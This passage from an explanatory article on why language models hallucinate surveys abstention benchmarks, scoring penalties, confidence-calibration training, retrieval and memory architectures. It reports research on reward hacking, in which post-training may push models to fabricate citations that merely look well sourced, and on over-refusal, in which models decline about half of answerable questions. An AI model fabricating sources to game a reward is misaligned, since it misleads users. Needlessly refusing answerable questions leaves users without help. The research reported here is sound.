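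| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 30% | 36% | 45% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 46% | 6% | 89% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 52% | 4% | 94% | 94% |

Every column except the last covers questions the models should answer. The two largest models have the best overall scores, and they almost always abstain on the questions meant to be declined. But when they lack the answer to an ordinary question, they guess about nine times out of ten, while the 3-billion-parameter model guesses only about half the time. Recognising a question that should be declined is evidently a different skill from detecting a gap in knowledge, so a benchmark that tests only the first can overstate how reliably a model abstains when it lacks the answer.

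The most knowledgeable models differ just as widely. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 led the first AA-Omniscience ranking with 39% accuracy each. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and declined or was partly right on 12%, while Grok 4 was wrong on 39% and declined or was partly right on 22%. Of the questions each model did not get fully right, GPT-5 answered 81% wrongly and Grok 4 64%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which replaced the first version in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The most accurate model on it, Claude Fable 5.1, gets 68% right. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong and declines or is partly right on 10%, so it answers falsely on more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't get fully right. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is only 11%. Gemini's net score of 54 implies that it gets about 59% right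 and 5% wrong, and declines or is partly right on 37%.

Errors per miss thus vary far more between recipes than between sizes. The fitted line drops by 13 points between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, while the gap between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini is about 95 points. Size is the main reason a model misses a question, but not the main reason it then makes something up. With a different recipe, falsehoods can even fall while misses rise. On the hardest questions, GPT-4.1 mini missed 68% and stated falsehoods on 67%, while GPT-5 mini missed 88% and stated falsehoods on 3%.

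A small model may still lose some correct answers by abstaining. GPT-5 mini's low accuracy may partly reflect answers it knew but withheld, and these tests don't separate those from answers it didn't know.

### What can distort the comparison

The two benchmarks use different prompts. Jackson and colleagues told the models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the general instruction is only to give direct, concise answers, and only the questions about researchers mention the option of not knowing. GPT-4.1 might well have guessed less under the first prompt, so rates from the two tests shouldn't go into one ranking, though comparisons within each test remain fair.

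Test makers also choose questions that are hard for strong models. Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to challenge the leading models in 2024, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that were still hard for models, even though Wikipedia contains every answer. Jackson and colleagues filtered their questions against models from many of the leading laboratories.

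This can hide part of the effect of size. Suppose the large invented model knows everything the small one does, and a test maker randomly discards 400 of the 600 questions the large model gets right. Of the 600 questions left in the test, the large model knows 200, or 33%, and the small one about 67, or 11%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 40 points to 22, although neither model has changed. The large model's errors per miss stay at 40%, because all its misses are still in the test. If the test maker also discarded the questions the large model declined to answer, its errors per miss would rise to 100%.

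Faulty questions count against models that answer. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, while one that declines is not penalized. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the original SimpleQA to 1,000 questions partly because some of the reference answers were incorrect. According to Sturb and LawrenceC, a quarter of the questions about researchers in the April version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* used a name shared by at least two researchers. These questions are concentrated in the harder tiers, where models miss most, so they make models that guess look somewhat worse than they are.

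Distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of another, usually larger one, makes it harder to tell whose training choices explain a model's behavior. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* looks for signs of distillation in shared mistakes. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer about a rare fact, whereas versions built on the same parameters do so on 30–55% of the questions that both get wrong. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max on 36–50% of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that it was trained on text from several models. A small model may pick up specific falsehoods from a larger one through distillation, and perhaps also its tendency to guess. Two models of different sizes from one developer are then not independent tests of the effect of size, especially if the smaller was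 trained on the larger one's output.

The sizes of most commercial models are not public. Artificial Analysis (2025) could give a figure for Grok 4 only because Elon Musk had mentioned that it has 3 trillion parameters, and could only guess that GPT-5 has fewer. Estimates based on factual knowledge are not a reliable substitute. Sturb and LawrenceC showed that changing one scoring rule moved the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion, and Li conceded in a reply that the method can't yet reliably size closed models. Using such estimates here would also be circular, because they assume the relation between size and knowledge that the comparison is meant to test.

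## Can a small model be trained to say that it does not know?

Two models can have similar amounts of knowledge but guess at very different rates, so guessing must depend partly on training. Training by reward reinforces whatever scores best, and most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that has never seen a person's birthday therefore scores higher on average by guessing a date than by declining to answer, because the guess will be right about once in 365 times.

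### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. The grader accepts at least one answer, so at least one candidate has some chance of being right. Giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining, which scores zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten tests from influential leaderboards and finds only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores an admission of failure no higher than an incorrect fix. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations, so a fabricated answer may still score higher than "I don't know". Developers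 use such scores to choose data, methods and final models, so a test can encourage guessing even if no model trains on it.

The remedy is to penalize errors, as the scoring rule for behavioural calibration does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only when confidence is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

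| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1, t = 0.5 | L = 3, t = 0.75 | L = 9, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when the penalty for an error is 3 points and abstain when it is 9. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

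Accuracy alone can favour the less reliable of two models, as it does with OpenAI's small models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues asked both models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first on their own and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
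| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate, though it makes almost four times as many errors. It loses its lead as soon as a wrong answer costs more than about 8% of what a right answer earns. (An earlier run, which Kalai and colleagues report in OpenAI's web article, gave the same picture: 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% declined for o4-mini, and 22%, 26% and 52% for GPT-5-mini.)

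In the last row of the table, GPT-5-mini was told to guess and answered another 61.7% of the questions. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of those it gave without being told to guess. Most of the answers it had withheld were guesses, but they included about a quarter of the answers it could get right.

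### Stating the penalty in the question

A penalty that appears only in the grading can't influence how a finished model answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. In February 2026 they tested the idea on four leading models with the same 4,326 questions.

One question is whether a developer would gain from adding a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently. It is then given the question with both answers and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands. Otherwise, the response becomes "I don't know". The check works because a model that is making up a date will often make up a different one the second time.

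Each arrow in the table goes from the figure without the check to the figure with it. The error rates are calculated from the difference between a model's accuracy and its score with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 not stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 71% → 73% |
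| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 46% → 47% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude. But it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who competes on accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of one point, the check improves every model's score.

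Most of this benefit comes from the penalty, since the check raises scores even when the question doesn't mention a penalty. Stating the penalty also makes the models more careful without the check. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains in the last column are weaker evidence because they come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues instead had the model pick the better of its two answers.

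Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the first penalty and fewer than 90% at the second. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models responded to the instruction by abstaining more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough.

### Is it easier for a small model to know its limits?

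OpenAI's web article argues that a small model may find it easier to know its limits, and gives questions in Māori as an example. A model that knows no Māori can decline them all, while one that knows some has to work out which it can answer.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that a model has the most difficulty judging its own answers when its accuracy is about 50%, because the outcome is then least predictable. A model that is right 6% of the time can make the correct decision on 94% of questions by always declining to answer. If a model is right half the time, always answering or always declining gives the correct decision on only half of the questions.

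However, a blanket refusal is accurate for the weaker model only because it gives up the 6% of answers the model would get right. To keep those answers, the model has to distinguish them from the other 94%, and nothing in the Māori example suggests that small models are better at this.

Early evidence suggested that small models are worse at recognizing what they don't know. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were right. In the same paper, models trained to predict whether they knew an answer did so fairly well, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, smaller models also overstated their confidence more than larger ones.

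In newer measurements, larger models don't always judge their own answers better. Wu and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then calculated how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when every right answer receives a higher confidence than every wrong one. It doesn't depend directly on how many answers are right, so it allows a fairer comparison between weak and strong models. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters and no special training, reached 0.72. GPT-5 reached 0.71 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.70. Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, was at chance.

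On the factual questions of SimpleQA, GPT-5 reached 0.84 and the small Qwen model only 0.56. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got 0.56, although it answered almost nine times as many questions correctly as Qwen. A model can evidently know many facts without reliably recognizing which ones it doesn't know. GPT-5's result shows that a strong model can do both, but we can't determine from this comparison whether that is due to its size or its training.

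A model may also have a usable sense of its confidence and still apply it badly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which the instructions told a model how confident it had to be to answer. Its abstentions depended on this threshold and on its own calibrated confidence much more than on the difficulty of the question. But the model was far too cautious. With a confidence of 80%, it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The fitted rule puts this tipping point at

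1.8 × confidence − 97.6%,

so at 90% confidence it would be about 64%. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment erred in the opposite direction. Errors of either kind leave room for improvement without any new knowledge, because the model only has to use its existing confidence differently.

### Teaching refusals by example

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it examples of abstention. The developer asks the model a set of questions with known answers, several times each. The developer keeps the known answers for questions the model gets right and replaces them with "I don't know" for questions it consistently gets wrong. The model then trains on both kinds of example.

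The refusal examples have to be based on the failures of the model being trained. Examples based on a larger model's failures would teach a small model to answer many questions that it can't answer correctly. The developer also has to decide how many failed attempts justify a refusal, which fixes a confidence threshold in advance. If the developer writes a refusal whenever fewer than half of the attempts are right, the model learns a threshold of about 0.5, and a user who needs 0.9 can't get it by asking.

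If a small model fails on 80% of the questions, 80% of its training examples will be refusals, and it may learn to refuse most questions instead of learning which ones to refuse. A developer can rebalance the examples, but then the proportion of refusals no longer reflects what the model knows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that supervised training on abstentions can help a model decline more of the questions it should decline, if developers apply it carefully.

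### Rewards with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning does not require prepared refusals. The model answers each question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, judges each attempt against the average score for the same question.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. It answers correctly once, incorrectly five times and with "I don't know" twice. If a right answer gets a reward of +1 and everything else gets −1, the average reward is −0.75. Wrong answers and refusals are both 0.25 below that average, so training discourages them equally. *TruthRL* (2025) raises the reward for "I don't know" to 0. The average is then −0.5, with refusals 0.5 above it and wrong answers 0.5 below it. Training now encourages refusals and discourages wrong answers, though it still encourages the right answer most.

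This reward can lead a model into what *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap". Early in training, most attempts at hard questions are wrong, so a refusal earns more than the average attempt. The model refuses more often, until all eight attempts are refusals. Since all eight then earn 0, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing more from the question. It ends up refusing questions that it could have learned to answer. *KARL* proposes rewards that take account of the model's knowledge. Small models should be more prone to the trap because more of their early attempts are wrong.

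The reward for abstaining controls how cautious the model becomes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* tested several reward values and found that moderate ones can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. This worked particularly well for larger models, so size may help a model learn when to abstain, even if a large model isn't required.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used an even stronger incentive on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. On short questions, a right answer and an admission of uncertainty both earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned 0. By the rule for thresholds, this corresponds to t = 1, so a model could earn the full reward by declining every question. The trained model still answered many questions. According to the paper, this is because the easiest way to earn the reward with little change to the model's behaviour is to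 keep the confident right answers and replace the doubtful ones with admissions of uncertainty.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B had a high error rate and rarely abstained, even on questions it couldn't answer. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test about named people and things, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, the science test. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so an accuracy of 30%, for example, would have stayed above 25.5%. If its refusals on PopQA had been random, it would have lost about 55% of its right answers, so it must have had some ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong.

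### Rewards for honest confidence

A model with a built-in confidence threshold suits only some users. Someone writing a pub quiz may want a guess at 30% confidence, while a pharmacist may want no answer below 99%. Wu and colleagues first tried to train the model to follow a threshold given in the question. They stated a random threshold t in every training question, with the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error.

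The 4-billion-parameter model learned to refuse more often, but it did not adjust its refusals to the threshold t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and remained overconfident at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noisy training signal. The size of the penalties may have contributed to the noise, since at a threshold of 0.99 the penalty for one error equals the reward for 99 right answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses the same problem with RLEC, a method it presents as making models adapt directly to a target in the prompt.

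The alternative is to have the model state its confidence and let a program compare it with the user's threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) does this by rewarding both the answer and the calibration of its confidence score. Wu and colleagues derive a reward of this type from the threshold rule.

For any threshold t, they give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which rescales the earlier penalties so that no error can cost more than 1 point. The program abstains whenever the stated confidence c is below t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

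2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

If the model states confidence c and its answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2cp − c². This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. When that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27. When c equals p, the expected reward is p², so the reward also favors more accurate answers and gives the model no incentive to become vague in order to be well calibrated.

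### A 4-billion-parameter model before and after

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with this reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on the 100 hard mathematics problems and then, without further training, on SimpleQA. In the table, the program abstains when its confidence is below 0.5, and a "right decision" means giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one.

| Test and model | Accuracy if it always answers | AUC | Right decisions |
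|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen3-4B before | 29.1% | 0.72 | 34% |
| Mathematics: trained only to be right | 36.1% | 0.79 | 39% |
| Mathematics: trained to state its confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 78% |
| Mathematics: GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 72% |
| SimpleQA: Qwen3-4B before | 6.2% | 0.56 | 14% |
| SimpleQA: trained to state its confidence | 5.8% | 0.70 | 54% |
| SimpleQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.56 | 55% |
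| SimpleQA: GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 73% |

In mathematics, the small model became better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although GPT-5 solved many more problems. Training on confidence didn't reduce the small model's accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it was trained for this kind of test and the large models were only prompted. Still, it shows that 4 billion parameters are enough for good self-assessment in a subject the model was trained on.

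The SimpleQA results are more relevant to arbitrary facts, because a model can often find a mistake in a calculation by going through the steps again but can't check a birthday that way. Some of the skill did carry over, as the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 without any training on factual questions. The figures also imply that training raised the share of questions the model declined from between 8% and 20% to between 48% and 60%, and lowered the share it answered falsely from between 80% and 86% to between 40% and 46%. Training therefore removed roughly half of the falsehoods with almost no loss of knowledge.

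But an error rate above 40% is still high. Under the same rule, GPT-5 would have given false answers to at most 27% of the questions. The trained model could correctly answer only 5.8% of them, so always declining would have been the right decision 94% of the time, while the model made the right decision only 54% of the time. By OpenAI's argument, this should have been an easy case because the model had almost no knowledge of the subject. The model still had to learn to recognize this, and practice in mathematics only partly taught it to.

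Wu and colleagues describe the small model's calibration on SimpleQA as comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.82 to 0.46, compared with 0.45 for Gemini, 0.31 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5. The small model therefore matched Gemini, which was itself badly calibrated, but remained well behind Grok and GPT-5. The results give more support to the claim that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge, because Gemini had much more knowledge than the small model but was hardly better calibrated.

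Not every method transferred from mathematics to factual questions. Wu and colleagues also used a critic, a second network that learns during training to predict whether an answer will earn the reward. When they used the critic's prediction as the model's confidence, the model made the right decision 80% of the time in mathematics, the best result there, but only 24% of the time on SimpleQA. A developer who wants a small model to abstain on questions about people and places should therefore train and test it on such questions.

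### Training that encourages fabrication

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo this work. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to give wrong answers about other facts rose in proportion. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had not yet learned the new facts.

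One explanation is that such examples, along with the facts, teach a model to give specific answers without grounds, because they reward it for stating answers it can't connect with anything it has stored. That would put small models at a disadvantage whenever developers reuse training material across model sizes. If a large model has stored the answers to 600 of 1,000 training questions and a small one has stored 200, the set contains 400 unfamiliar facts for the large model and 800 for the small one. Distillation from a larger model carries the same risk, since the larger model's answers draw on facts that the smaller one lacks.

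In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined whether post-training encourages models to invent sources. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is whether an answer looks well sourced. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it, and checking takes a lot of work.

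Naboulsi registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. His 900 questions covered US court cases, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third asked for real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. He put them to twelve versions of open models, from base models to fully post-trained ones, and later added three more. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters.

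Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but reduced it in the three original base models. These effects differed by 47.8 percentage points with twelve models and 41.5 with fifteen. The effect of asking for a longer answer differed from that of asking for citations by 28.4 points in a corrected analysis, but by only 12.6 in the registered one.

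Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation is greatest, but this did not happen. His answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that was only following instructions would also supply citations when asked for them. The measurements also have weaknesses. A language model with web search judged whether each source existed, and it tended to mark real works as invented when its searches worked badly. Only one person labelled the answers used to check this judge.

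The study is still evidence that fabricated references have causes other than missing knowledge. The base models had stored no more references than their post-trained versions but fabricated far fewer. This may be partly because base models give fewer references of any kind. Allowing these models to abstain made little difference, and they almost never did. Settling whether rewards cause the problem would require an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

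### Refusing too much, and users who want an answer

A model can also learn to be too cautious. In *KGHaluBench*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. Such models state fewer falsehoods but are less useful. As with limited memory, fabricating less means answering fewer questions, and a small model already has fewer answers to give.

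Developers may object that people prefer confident answers, so a model that often declines will lose users to one that doesn't. Naboulsi's results give this some support. He built a preference model that used only the surface features of an answer's citations, and it favoured post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A hurried reader may choose in a similar way. Leaderboards add to the pressure, because reducing hallucinations often lowers a model's published accuracy.

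Kalai and colleagues reply that the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model that guesses on request and abstains otherwise can both please users and be reliable. GPT-5-mini did this on SimpleQA, where it overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the instructions asked for guesses.

Kalai and colleagues partly acknowledge a gap in this reply. Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be before it answers, so the developer must choose a default under commercial pressure. A confidence score beside each answer would leave the choice to the user, but some people ignore such warnings.

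A model that doesn't know an answer can do more than refuse or guess confidently. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines to answer tell the user where to find reliable information. Wu and colleagues had their small model write a full solution and mark its confidence in each step, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones.

The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so Wu and colleagues had to combine the confidence scores for the steps into one. Multiplying them can hide the weak step. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which may suit a wrong solution, but no single step stands out. If the lowest score is used instead, overall confidence can be 11% only when a particular step scores 11%. Training with this rule raised the AUC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication. A user then gets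 a complete answer and a fairly good indication of which part to check.

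## Can reasoning, retrieval or external memory get round the limit?

A model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to store it in its parameters, which is why retrieval reduces hallucination, according to Guo and Li. The model's memory capacity doesn't limit how many facts it can use from a separate store. A fact can also be added to the store from a single mention, whereas a network needs many mentions to learn it. Some designs instead attach a very large table of extra parameters to a small network and read only a small part of it at a time. Reasoning adds no stored facts, but it can help a model recall those it already has.

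### Small models with a search tool

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt before the question. In many newer systems, the model decides when to search and what for. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Half of its 1,188 questions have an answer. The others include who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is, which doesn't specify the country or the US state. On these, the model should decline to answer or point out the problem.

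Each arrow in the table goes from the figure without search to the figure with it.

| Model | Right, when there is an answer | Answered anyway, when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 39.2% → 72.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% → 64.2% | 46.5% → 50.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 71.3% | 48.0% → 51.5% |
| Average of all nine | 55.5% → 68.8% | 45.3% → 52.3% |

With search, the 3-billion-parameter Llama answered more questions correctly than the 70-billion-parameter one did without it, so retrieval can evidently replace much of the knowledge that a small model lacks. But eight of the nine models also answered more of the unanswerable questions when they could search. Hermes3-3B, another developer's fine-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, did worse overall with search. Across both halves of the test, it correctly answered or declined 48% of the questions without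 search and 41% with it. Since the two models are the same size, Hermes's much larger loss comes from post-training, not size.

These figures show fabrication only on the unanswerable questions. On the others, they don't separate wrong answers from refusals.

### Deciding to search and using the result

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions that went beyond their stored knowledge. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast got 83% right, but Mistral Small gained little or nothing. Mistral Small searched for 34% of the questions that explicitly mentioned a time and only 2% of the rest. When it didn't search, it often abstained rather than make up an answer.

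Small models may also rely on false information stored in their parameters over a retrieved document. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) examined 66 questions that a search agent with 1.7 billion parameters got wrong and its larger teacher model got right. In 33 cases, the small model relied on false stored information or treated what it had found as unreliable. In 23, it hadn't retrieved enough, and some cases involved both problems. Before the teacher model was used to train it, the same small model wrote that it would look up the director of *The Great Silence*, made no search, and then named Sergio Leone instead of Sergio Corbucci.

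The most pessimistic results come from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), which tested models with a passage that was certain to contain the answer. Given that passage, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously missed, and it missed 42% of those it had previously got right. Overall, the passage raised its accuracy by just 4.2 percentage points. With passages from an ordinary search, accuracy fell by about 3 points.

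These figures may understate what small models can do. The scoring required an exact match, and a more lenient count raises the 14.6% to about 21%. More importantly, Pandey chose each passage because it contained the words of the answer, which doesn't guarantee that it addressed the question. A passage that mentions Paris in passing doesn't help a model work out where a treaty was signed. The collection held only 2% of Wikipedia but supplied a matching passage for 76% of the questions, so many matches were probably coincidences.

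Newer models trained in tool use gain more from web search. In a preliminary test on French trivia, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that web search raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 47% to 79%, while the older Llama-3.1-8B went from 51% to 63%. A model's size still affects how much it benefits from a retrieved document. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and found that retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small, lightly trained models, but raised accuracy most in larger ones. The two measures can differ because a document can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable.

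Many models fabricate even when given the relevant document. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on documents of about 32,000 tokens, and only seven fabricated less than 10% of the time at their best settings. GLM 4.5 fabricated 1.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Size had no consistent effect within this family, and the choice of family mattered more than size.

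### Models that look facts up instead of memorising them

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for memorising facts even if it will later have a search tool. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, removed this reward. Later work calls such models Limited Memory Language Models. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on these examples then marked the facts in a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. Each fact became a database entry that links a name and a relation, such as Napoleon and birth date, to a value. The database has 54.6 million entries.

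A lookup request and its result come before each fact in the training text. The training loss excludes the result, so memorising it does not lower the loss. The model still learns when to make a request, how to word it and how to continue after the result. When the trained model writes a request, a program finds the closest entry and inserts its value into the text.

The researchers trained models with 124 to 382 million parameters and compared each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. They had the models write short biographies and calculated the FActScore, the share of claims that a reference source supports. For the largest size, lookups raised the score from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

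FActScore measures fabrication, but the model with lookups reduced it less than the scores suggest. The scores include a penalty for short texts. Without it, the reference source supported 16.6% of the ordinary model's roughly 32 claims per biography and 32.7% of the roughly 34 made by the model with lookups. Supported claims roughly doubled, from 5 to 11 per biography, while unsupported claims fell only from about 27 to 23. The score also doesn't show whether the model would decline to write about someone missing from the database.

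With a complete list and exact matching, a program could easily decline by rejecting any name that isn't on the list. The lookup program instead accepts approximate matches above a similarity threshold. A threshold low enough to catch different wordings may also allow matches to the wrong person or relation.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written request with a search that uses the list of numbers the network has computed at that point in the text. The index returns a short phrase from a source document. It can therefore cover facts that don't fit the pattern of name, relation and value, and the Wikipedia index grew to about 240 million entries. With 360 million parameters, the model scores about as well on SimpleQA Verified as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two commercial models presumably answered from their parameters, so the result demonstrates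 the value of the index more than the ability of the small network. The search always finds a closest entry, so the model still has to detect when that entry doesn't answer the question.

### Large memories around a small core

An external memory can also consist of parameters. In the Apple project *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by content, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on. Each group has its own block of parameters. A program finds the groups that best match a question, from broad to narrow, and adds their blocks to the MLP layers of a small core network. During training, each block changes only in response to documents from its own group, so unrelated text can't overwrite the facts in it.

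The table gives average accuracy on seven tests that require specific knowledge. As a control, the researchers trained one general block of the same size, which the model uses for every question.

| Core | Blocks in use | All blocks | Core alone | With general block | With matching blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
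| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The gain is largest for rare facts. On the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements, the largest core went from 17% to 83%.

The smallest core needs 4.6 billion extra parameters to match an ordinary 410-million-parameter model on these tests, so the design doesn't store facts more densely. Its advantage is that most of the parameters can stay on disk. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest core and its active blocks take up about 3 gigabytes, which fits in the 4 gigabytes of memory on the laptop described earlier. The full bank takes up 42 gigabytes of slower storage.

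Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses a simpler key. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a table that the network reads at every position in the text. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers. The network then adds the contents of those rows to its own calculation, weighted by how well they fit the context.

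Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary mixture of experts, and in the other a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts per layer. The table raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz test, from 48.8% to 50.7%, but on PopQA, which asks about less famous things, only from 19.2% to 19.4%. The score on a set of reasoning tasks rose more, from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network no longer needs several layers just to recognise a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales".

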